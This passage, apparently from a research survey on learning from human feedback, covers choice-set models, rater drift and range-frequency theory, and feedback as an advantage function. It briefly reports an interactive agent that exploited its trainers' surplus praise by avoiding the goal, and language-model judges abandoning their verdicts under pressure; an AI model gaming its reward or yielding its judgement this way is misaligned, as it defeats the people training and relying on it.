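If raters only pick a favourite, the conversion fails. A majority rater's favourite beats the GPT-3.5 answer once, and its other two wins are over copies of itself. A minority rater's favourite beats three GPT-4 answers. For every 100 raters, the GPT-4 style gets 70 wins over the other style and the GPT-3.5 style gets 90, the same ratio that caused the logit model's error.

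Some algorithms fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning aims for a policy that writes each style as often as people prefer it, and scores each response by the log of the policy's own probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer a style with 10 possible phrasings, and 40% prefer one with 100. To match the pairwise choices, each phrasing in the majority's style must be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing in the other. The total probabilities of the two styles are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the policy writes the majority's style only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which also compares raw probabilities. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be phrased in more ways than a short one.

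Standard RLHF avoids this problem on pairs because its reward model is separate from the policy's probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also avoids it. DPO divides the policy's probability for a response by the starting policy's, which cancels the number of phrasings.

Interest in larger menus is growing again. Tang and Feng train policies on raters' favourite response, or top few, from a larger set, and report better results than pairwise methods on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. But one of their two versions uses Luce's formula, and their framework assumes that the other responses affect a choice only through their scores. It therefore treats two copies of one answer the same as two different answers of equal quality, so the miscounting remains possible.

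### Choices from a set that nobody listed

A person who steers a robot arm, rewrites a chatbot's answer or hits an off switch is also choosing, but no screen shows the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general recipe for learning from such behaviour. It has four parts:

- The choice set C contains everything the person could have done instead.
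- The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward r applies to what the robot does and cannot be computed for a sentence or the press of a button.
- The Boltzmann likelihood gives the chance of choosing option c as P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every c′ in C. Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and has nothing to do with the training penalty of the same name. At β = 0 she chooses at random.
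- Bayes' rule updates the learner's beliefs about the reward: P(r | c) is proportional to P(c | r, C) × P(r).

If C contains two outputs shown on a screen and ψ leaves them unchanged, the likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model. Other kinds of feedback differ in C and ψ.

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the options mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Those behaviours |
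| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have demonstrated | Those behaviours |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping here or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot understands | Any behaviour that obeys the instruction |

Much of the information in a person's feedback can come from the options they rejected. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that, so the robot can infer that they want something else. Someone who presses the off switch could have let the robot continue, so whatever it was about to do must have been worse than stopping. Researchers still use this reasoning. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and off switches.

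An unlisted set lets the person search through countless possibilities without anyone having to display them. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations taught the learner most at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. Jeon and colleagues also warn that an unlisted set is "risky", because the learner may be wrong about which options it contains.

The same risk arises when people can choose how to give feedback. If a person deliberately switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path, she has rejected every possible correction. In one simulated world, all the corrections led through lava, and a learner that took this into account became more certain that lava was bad. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate formed badly distorted beliefs. Similarly, a chatbot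 user who clicks thumbs-down instead of typing a correction may just be in a hurry.

### Five ways to get the set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also stocks a cheaper packet with more peanuts in dull packaging, but she never noticed it. A robot that assumes she considered both packets concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

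Applying the recipe to invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about packaging or value. The packet she would prefer has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 2. If the assumed choice set contains both packets, a packaging lover would buy the flashy one with a probability of 88% and a value seeker with a probability of 12%, so the robot becomes 88% sure that she loves packaging. If the set contains only the packet she noticed, both kinds of shopper would be certain to buy it, so the robot correctly stays at 50%.

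Freedman and colleagues sort errors about the choice set into five classes, based on whether the person had access to the best option and how the robot's assumed set differs from hers. They leave out cases in which she chooses something outside the robot's assumed set, since the robot would then detect the error.

| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret |
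|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some options and adds others | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Omits some options and adds others | No clear direction | 2.059 |

The numbers come from four simulated gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares, in which a robot travels from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, with lava in between. The robot was given the reward for reaching the goal but not the penalties for lava and for each step. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and the robot inferred the penalties twice, once using her true set and once using a wrong one. Regret is how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, so a negative value means it did better with the wrong set. Each class had 24 trials.

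The median regret was zero in every class, because a moderate error in the robot's beliefs often left its best route unchanged. The average for B3 is high because of a few trials with very high regret, up to 24.7, and it is imprecise because there were so few trials overall. Those high regrets occurred because inference goes most wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. The robot then learns the opposite of what she wants.

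This can happen only in B3. In the A classes, the person picks the best option there is, so the robot's set contains nothing better. In B2, the robot's set includes everything she could have done, including the options she rejected as worse. In B3, those rejected options may be missing. Freedman and colleagues describe a person with two terrible routes who picks the one with slightly less lava. If all the other routes in the robot's set are shorter and cross less lava, the robot concludes that she prefers longer routes and more lava.

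They also tested a mistake that real people might make. To a person, "goal" can mean the place where the route ends, so the simulated person considered only routes that finished there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and also considered a route that avoided the lava without ending at the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route through lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected the lava-free one. The robot was less certain than it would have been with the right set (an entropy change of −0.614), but it still acted badly, with a regret of 0.666.

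Freedman and colleagues prove that choice-set errors can also cancel out, under two conditions. The person must be as likely to have set X while the robot assumes Y as to have Y while the robot assumes X, and the person must make the same choice from either set. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. This is why the averages for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

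The theorem is not very reassuring in practice, because errors do not cancel if they mostly run in one direction. People often overlook options such as a packet of peanuts, but it is probably rarer for a robot to overlook an option that a person has noticed, at least when the robot assumes that everything physically possible was available.

### Whether to assume too much or too little

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, considered people with limited control over a robot. Someone uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even her best attempt spills three-quarters of it. If the robot assumes she could have made any movement, it will infer that she wanted to spill the coffee, since most alternatives spill less. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend comparing her attempt only with movements that are similar or simpler. Most of those spill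 more, so the robot can infer that she was trying to keep the cup level.

They prove that, if the person always picks her best option, assuming too large a set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes too small a set, the robot at worst learns nothing, as with the shopper who noticed only one packet. The robot also can't simply wait for the person's demonstrations to reveal her limits, because someone who can either tilt the cup or flip it over, with β = 5, has at most a 29% chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations.

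The robot therefore has to generate the alternatives itself. Jonnavittula and Losey derive them from the person's own movement by adding small random errors, using fewer joystick commands, or changing the commands less often. In a study with ten students and a real robot arm, this method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that allowed every movement or one that added only random errors. The students could not perform the tasks properly, and a small assumed choice set should do best in such cases.

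Freedman and colleagues instead suggest erring towards a large set, because this makes the mostly harmless class A2 more likely and the disastrous B3 less likely. The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set makes the robot overconfident, while the robots in the gridworlds became underconfident.

The disagreement about confidence probably depends on which options the robot adds. An extra option that would have been much better under some reward is evidence against that reward, and makes the robot more certain. If people sometimes make mistakes, an extra option that resembles the demonstration weakens the evidence, because it takes probability away from the demonstration under the rewards that favour both. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes the person makes no mistakes, but their simulations allowed mistakes and showed the same overconfidence.

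Which set to assume depends mostly on whether the person could have chosen the best option. The gain from a large set averaged only 0.04 in A2, while the loss averaged 0.228 in B2, where the best option was out of her reach. The coffee carrier's situation is like B2, and so is that of a labeler who writes a model answer about tax law, because she can only write what she knows. For people like these, a small set seems safer. A large set makes more sense when the person could have chosen nearly anything the robot considers.

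A learner should in any case allow for people making mistakes when they choose. Kaufmann and colleagues report a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a learner that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error in its model of the person, whereas one that uses the Boltzmann model tolerates a fairly wide range of errors.

Developers can also reduce the learner's guesswork by adding a missing option to the ones labelers see. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model for labelers who are allowed to reject every response. Rejection has a score of zero, so a positive score means that a response is good enough for its prompt, and a negative score means that it isn't. Ordinary pairwise scores don't show whether a response is good enough, because a labeler who must pick one of two answers gives the same kind of label whether both are good or both are bad.

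### Grouping similar options

One remedy for near-copies is to make them share the probability that a single option would get. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this for robot movements. If there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right path lowers the left path's probability to 25%. The LESS model divides each path's strength e^r by a measure of how many similar paths there are, which keeps the left path near 50%.

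In a test of this prediction with online participants, 47.5% of those who saw one good path on each side chose the left. A separate group of 37 people saw one path on the left and three on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result is clearly inconsistent with the Boltzmann model, although the group was too small to distinguish 41% from 47.5%. It also provides some evidence that real people, and not only simulated raters, treat similar options nearly as one.

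The correction works exactly for the Oppenheimer answers. If the three GPT-4 answers count as copies, the correction divides each one's strength by three. The scores that fit a 70–30 split then put the GPT-4 style ahead by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, the same gap that pairwise comparisons would give.

The correction helps only if people choose this way. In simulations, LESS inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people followed LESS, and worse when they followed the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm. When the robot learned from one person at a time and considered few alternative movements, its results usually changed less with the choice of alternatives if it used LESS. When it pooled all 12 demonstrations, they changed less if it used the Boltzmann model.

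With text, the hardest part would be measuring similarity. Two answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine share nearly every word, but a rater who knows the right dose won't treat them as copies. If a developer groups them by wording, the good answer will share its probability with a dangerous one. The measure has to reflect the differences that raters care about, and those differences are much of what the reward model was supposed to learn.

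Economists have other models that relax IIA. In a nested logit, people in effect choose a group and then an option within it, which fits the dog lovers and cat lovers well. Pitis considers it the natural remedy for RLHF, but says that building RLHF on it is an open direction. A mixed logit lets an option's score vary from person to person, and *MixDPO* (2026) uses it in preference training for language models.

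All these models need to know which options go together, and pairwise labels may not contain that information. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model in which each option's value follows a bell curve across people and the values of different options can be correlated. Infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same pairwise choices. In the pet example, a population of dog lovers and cat lovers splits 50–50 on every pair drawn from "dog", "cat" and "feline", just as it would if everyone chose at random. Only a choice among all three separates the two cases. The dog and cat lovers give "dog" 50% and "cat" and "feline" 25% each, while random choice gives each option a third.

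So comparing answers in pairs keeps a developer from miscounting copies, but it also hides which answers raters regard as copies. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that having raters choose the best of three answers is enough to recover the correlations. Their proof about pairs uses only the overall split on each pair. A developer who also records which rater made each choice has more information, because someone who picks "cat" over "dog" will usually also pick "feline" over "dog".

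## How earlier outputs and the way of asking shift a rater's standard

A rater who sees two answers may also be comparing them with one she read earlier. By the middle of a long project, she has judged hundreds of outputs, most of them from earlier versions of the policy. If those outputs set her standard, they are one source of concept shift.

### Contrast and assimilation

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes two opposite ways earlier items can shift a judgment. In a contrast effect, the current item seems less like the earlier ones, so a decent answer looks good after a run of poor ones. In assimilation, the current item seems more like the earlier ones, so the same answer looks worse after that run.

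A rater's last score can pull the next score towards it, while the quality of the last item pushes the next score the opposite way, an effect called contrast. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people who rated faces one after another scored the current face 0.21 units higher for every extra unit they had given the previous one, but lower when the previous face was more attractive. *Sequential effects in preference decision* suggests that contrast appears when people actively compare items, as most raters of AI outputs have to do.

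Ordinary text labeling may also show a contrast effect. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) mentions an annotator who, after several highly subjective texts in a row, tended to score the next ones as less subjective. This is one person's impression, but it comes from real annotation work.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the items. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), crowdworkers overestimated the first large item they met, but position made little difference on average over all possible orders. A developer who is training a policy can't shuffle fully, because the strong outputs don't exist yet when the raters judge the weak ones. Every rater who stays for the whole project sees them in roughly the same order, and the effects don't average out. (Contrast is also a rival explanation for the virtual-dog experiment in the next section.)

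### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people rate an item by its place among the others they have in mind. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write the theory as

Range-frequency theory models a rater's judgment of an output as J = w × R + (1 − w) × F. The range term, R = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min), is where the output's quality S falls between the worst and best outputs the rater is comparing it with. The frequency term, F = (i − 1) / (N − 1), depends on the output's rank i among those N outputs, counting from the worst. The weight w sets how much each term counts. Under this model, the same output can get a different rating when the earlier outputs change, even though its quality hasn't.

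S is the item's actual value, and R is its distance from the lowest value in the set, as a fraction of the range from lowest to highest. F is its rank as a fraction, where i is its position counting from the bottom and N is the number of items. The weight w sets how much R matters compared with F. J runs from 0 to 1, so on a seven-point scale the rating is 1 + 6J.

Suppose an answer is worth 60 out of 100 and the rater gives range and rank equal weight. The table shows how she rates it when it is one of six answers she has in mind.

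| Quality of the six answers | Range value R | Rank value F | Rating of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 70 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 20, 60, 75, 80, 90, 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 50, 60, 75, 80, 90, 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The answer gets nearly a 6 after a weak run and a 2 after a strong one. The middle rows have the same best and worst answers, so the difference in rank alone lowers the rating by 1.8 points. The formula also implies that average ratings may not show progress. If every answer improves by 20 points and the rater forgets the old ones, the ranges and ranks stay the same, and so does the average rating.

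Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of rank almost exactly as in the middle rows, in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* They asked 152 students how prompt they would consider various waiting times for feedback on their work. Both lists that tested rank ran from 9 to 63 days, but 23 days was the second shortest wait on one and the fifth shortest on the other. Students were more satisfied with 23 days when it was the second shortest. They saw the whole list on one sheet, so the result supports the formula but is not evidence about memory.

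Tripp and Brown gave 40 students a sequence of 69 payments each, in credits, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each payment from 1 to 7. Everyone got the same total, but half the students got mostly payments near the top of the range, and the other half got mostly payments near the bottom. Average satisfaction was 4.49 in the first group and 3.77 in the second. The rival theory that people compare each payment with the average payment predicts no difference, because the two groups had equal averages. But it still described 16 of the 37 students in the analysis better than range-frequency theory did, so raters may not all use the same kind of standard.

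The theory doesn't specify how long old items stay in mind. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) had people sort 30 numbers or arcs into five categories, and the pattern of the first five often lasted to the thirtieth. How full a category was after five items correlated with how full it was after thirty (0.38 to 0.76), partly because the thirty include the first five. If early outputs have a similarly lasting effect, a rater who started on the weak model may stay more lenient than one hired later, and the two would then disagree because of when they joined.

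### Ratings may move while choices hold

Under range-frequency theory, a better item never gets a lower rating than a worse one in the same set. A rater's scores can therefore shift a lot without changing which of two answers she prefers, at least when the answers differ in only one quality.

Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, found roughly this pattern with 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online. In each of 48 rounds, participants learned the values of three coloured coins. Each coin appeared three times with a cloud of dots, one dot per point. Participants estimated each coin's value, then chose repeatedly between two or three of the coins. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 points, the next best 5 points less, and the third either 18 or 40.

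When the third coin was worth 40, people gave lower estimates for both of the better coins. But they chose the best coin over the second best about as often as before, whether or not the third coin was on the screen. What people had learned earlier influenced their estimates, while the options on the screen had no detectable effect.

The estimates shifted in the direction a contrast effect predicts, but range-frequency theory doesn't explain the details as well. Under that theory, the estimate for the best of three coins should not have changed, because that coin always has the top range value and the top rank. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos propose instead that people compare the coins in pairs from memory and value each by how often it wins. A stronger third coin wins more of these comparisons, which leaves fewer wins for the other two.

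This is encouraging for developers who collect comparisons, but AI answers have many qualities that raters must weigh together. Suppose the rater from the first section, who once preferred a smooth summary to an accurate one, ranks fluency and accuracy separately among the summaries she remembers and adds the results. Early on, 40% of those summaries fall between the two in fluency and 5% in accuracy, so she picks the smooth one. Once the policy writes fluently, the percentages may be reversed, and she picks the accurate one. This is a prediction from the theory that the coin experiment could not have tested, because coins have only one quality.

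A language-model judge sees earlier items and verdicts only if the developer includes them in its context. *AMEL* (2026) tested models by having them judge 21 items in a single conversation, with their own earlier verdicts in view. When the items were ordered from clear yes to clear no, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. The paper interprets this as growing bias, but a perfect judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse, and the overall bias in that order was not significant. In a mixed order, the models leaned towards "no" overall, with no trend over the conversation. A developer can prevent earlier verdicts from influencing later ones by starting a new conversation for each item.

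### The wording and order of the questions

The way questions are asked can also shift a rater's standard. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. Survey researchers have long known that such changes affect answers, and that they affect answers about opinion more than answers about fact, so labels for tone or harm should be more sensitive to them than labels for arithmetic.

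If a developer redesigns the labeling page in the same week a new policy goes live, a jump in the labels could come from either change. Keeping the old page for some raters would separate the two effects.

### Criteria drift

A rater may change her criteria as well as how strictly she applies them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who use language models at work evaluate a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria with the help of a software tool and marked outputs good or bad.

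Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs failed, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People work out the criteria they need for grading by grading outputs.

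Loosening the rule was arguably an error. The task had not changed, and an application that needed a clean list of names still needed one. The two participants had merely got used to a model that couldn't produce it, and they might have tightened the rule again with a better model. Labels made this way depend partly on which model the rater was watching.

One can also argue that a shift in standard is learning. One participant started to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be only after seeing some outputs keep the hashtag in "#Nike" and others give plain "Nike", so there was no earlier standard to depart from. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes, and then regrade. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, as people do when they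 think they were wrong the first time.

Each answer seems right about some revisions. A rater who has learned a criterion would apply it to the old outputs too, and would keep it whichever model came next. A rule about hashtags probably passes that test. The relaxed rule about proper nouns passes only if "most" was good enough for the application all along. In either case, the old grades no longer match the new criteria, and somebody has to redo or discard them.

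Consistency checks can make the problem worse by leading raters to report opinions they don't hold. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to match earlier grades, which made the labels look consistent.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to what the model did. They conclude that replacing the model could restart the drift. This is plausible, but they infer it from nine people in sessions of about an hour, and the study did not compare groups who graded different models.

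### How firm the labels are to begin with

Raters sometimes contradict themselves when nothing has changed, so a developer needs to know how often this happens before attributing a changed label to the policy. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 17% of the scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

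In 44 of the PRISM cases, the rater saw exactly the same prompt and response each time. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these cases to the rater having no real preference. One person, for example, scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attribute another 14 to preferences made up on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Contrast could also produce such gaps if the rater had just read something much better or much worse.

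The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which is why removing inconsistent raters can reverse a majority. The remaining raters aren't necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

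None of this measures the influence of the policy, but it does set the level that any such influence has to exceed.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty online participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. Some defended the rejected response in detail, including one who praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet. Earlier experiments had found this effect, known as choice blindness, with photographs of faces and with political opinions.

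The experiment undermines the use of written explanations to check labels, since people explained choices they hadn't made about as fluently as their own. The 91% is not an error rate for the labels themselves, because a normal project records the choice before any swap could happen, and a person can choose sensibly between two unfamiliar texts and soon forget which was which. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the choices may have been close or careless. Wu did not vary which policy wrote the responses, so the result is not evidence either way on whether raters' standards follow the policy.

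In the second experiment, fifteen language models judged 200 pairs, and Wu then told each model, without pressing it, that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models had chosen without giving reasons, four accepted it significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Openly pressing models to change their minds worked far more often, with a median success rate of 91% across thirteen models. These models are no longer current, but the test shows that a judge's second answer can depend on what the developer says about its first. Asking again in a fresh conversation is a better check of stability than asking "are you sure?"

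In the third experiment, Wu measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by training models of two sizes on a public preference dataset with the winner and loser swapped in a random share of pairs. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it in the larger. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

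Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer one response 88% of the time, the score gap between the two responses is 2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, the preferred response's recorded share falls to 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%, and the gap halves to about 1. The preferred response still scores higher, and would until half the labels were reversed. Random instability therefore mostly makes a reward model less confident. A standard that moves with the policy is a different problem because it pushes many labels in the same direction.

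In Wu's test, reversing the preference labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The test was harsher than real rating, since unsure raters would still get about half of the close pairs right. But close pairs become more common as a policy's responses grow more alike, so the same inconsistent raters could do more damage late in training than at the start.

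## Feedback as a comparison with what the agent does now

A piano teacher may praise a beginner for playing a piece with three wrong notes, then criticize an advanced pupil for playing it the same way. She is deliberately comparing each pupil's playing with how that pupil normally plays, whereas raters' standards can also drift without their noticing. If people train AI agents in the same way as the teacher, an action can earn praise early in training and criticism later, and an algorithm that treats praise as a fixed rating of the action may learn the wrong thing.

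Engineers have built learning algorithms on three assumptions about praise: that it is a reward the agent should maximize, that it marks an action as correct, and that it marks an action as better than what the agent usually does.

### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest approach treats the trainer's feedback as reward and has the agent maximize the total. This can create a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that returns the agent to its starting point with more reward than punishment. For example, if an owner gives her dog a biscuit for each step towards the house, the dog may learn to walk back and forth along the path to collect biscuits instead of going inside.

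*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people avoid creating such cycles. In the study, 39 people helped train virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden to a house, on a grid of nine tiles. Each person watched 24 different dogs make one move each, and responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). One loop takes a dog three steps along the path in the right direction and then back to the start through the garden. On average, the feedback for that loop added up to +1.20, so a dog that only wanted rewards would have gone round it forever.

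Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one positive cycle. Thirty-five said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so most of them did not think that dogs were too short-sighted to exploit such a cycle. The share who created a positive cycle barely changed when the slider offered only physical feedback, such as taps and rubs (36 of 40 people), or only spoken feedback (35 of 40).

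Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate which behaviour they want. The experiments in *Punishment* support this, since people expected punishments that carried a message but imposed no loss to work as well as those that did impose one. An agent should therefore interpret feedback instead of trying to collect rewards, though these findings don't establish what the message is.

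### Praise as a verdict on the action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a framework called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It treats feedback as a complete judgment of an action. The trainer has already considered where the action leads, so the agent doesn't have to. Learning goes as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, and the trainer responds with a number H, such as +1 or −1.
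2. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so if the agent acts quickly, the algorithm divides the credit among its recent actions.
3. The algorithm keeps an estimate Ĥ(s, a) of the feedback for each action, and adjusts it to reduce the error H − Ĥ(s, a).
4. In the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

Zhang and colleagues write TAMER's assumption as H(s, a) ≈ Q^π_H(s, a), where π_H is the ideal policy the trainer has in mind. That policy stays the same throughout training, so the correct score for each action does too. This is the usual assumption about labels from the first section, applied to actions instead of texts.

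TAMER avoids positive reward cycles because the agent never adds up future praise. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a later version that did. It performed better when the researchers changed the layout of a grid, but it also exploited its trainers' tendency to give more praise than criticism. If a task ends at the goal, the praise ends there too, so an agent that maximizes total praise does better by never reaching the goal. The designers solved this by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal.

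### Praise as a comparison with the current policy

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that human feedback is closer to the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here Q and V are the action value and state value from the first section, so the advantage is what the agent gains by taking this action once instead of acting as usual. (An advantage measured against the best possible policy can also serve as a model of comparisons, as the next section explains.)

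Suppose an agent in some state can take three actions, with action values of 0, 5 and 10. It already behaves well everywhere else, so these values do not change while it learns what to do in this state. The table shows each action's advantage as the agent's policy changes.

| What the agent usually does | V | Worst action (Q = 0) | Middle action (Q = 5) | Best action (Q = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
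| Almost always the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Almost always the middle | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Worst 20%, middle 20%, best 60% | 7 | −7 | −2 | +3 |
| Almost always the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 when the agent habitually takes the worst action and −5 when it habitually takes the best. The action leads to the same outcome in both cases, but V is 0 in the first and 10 in the second.

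Behaviour analysts, who study how rewards and punishments change behaviour, teach trainers three strategies. MacGlashan and colleagues show that a trainer whose feedback equals the advantage will follow all three.

- **Diminishing returns** means gradually praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. As the probability of the best action approaches 1, V approaches that action's Q, so its advantage shrinks to zero. The trainer's work tapers off, and she never has to announce that training is over.
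- **Differential feedback** means responding more strongly to larger changes. For an agent that habitually takes the worst action, the best action earns twice as much as the middle one, which tells the agent what to learn most urgently.
- **Policy shaping** means praising an imperfect action while it improves on the learner's habits and criticizing it once the learner can do better. This gives the learner a direction even if it never stumbles on the best action. (A learning algorithm with the same name is unrelated.)

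The table also shows why advantages are awkward to store. The gaps between actions are 5 in every row, so changing the policy shifts all the scores equally without changing their order. But scores from different rows are not comparable. A record that combined the middle action's +5 from the first row with the best action's +3 from the third would rank the middle action above the best one.

Average feedback is also a poor measure of progress. Advantages always average zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. In the third row, for example, 0.2 × (−7) + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 0. An agent that has become perfect gets no feedback when it continues as before and criticism when it makes a mistake, but never praise. Range-frequency theory predicts a similar average for ratings, although for a different reason.

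### The virtual-dog experiment

To test whether people judge actions this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants learned that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. Good dogs took the shortest route that avoided green.

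Each participant then watched three walks and used a slider to give feedback after every step. The slider ran from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero, and had labels for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. In the first two walks, the dog was bad for one group (the improving condition), alright for another (steady) and good for the third (degrading). In the third walk, every dog took the alright route, regardless of the feedback it had received. The researchers compared the three groups' responses to the first step of that walk.

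| Condition | First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The tests against zero are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. A Kruskal-Wallis test found a difference among the three conditions (p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann-Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving condition differed from both the steady and degrading conditions (p < 0.01 each), which did not differ from each other.

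People tended to reward a step to the left if their dog had been bad and punish the same step if it had been alright or good. If their feedback had depended only on the action, it would have been the same in all three groups. The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence that people rewarded the improving dogs, because a two-sided test of the latter would give a p-value of about 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, but the means, standard deviations and test statistics would roughly fit 15 to 20 people in each group.

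However, the results do not match the advantage very well. In the steady condition, the dog did exactly what it always did, so the advantage of its step was zero, yet its feedback was −18.3. The degrading dogs should have received the harshest feedback. Instead, theirs was slightly milder than the steady dogs', though the difference could easily be due to chance.

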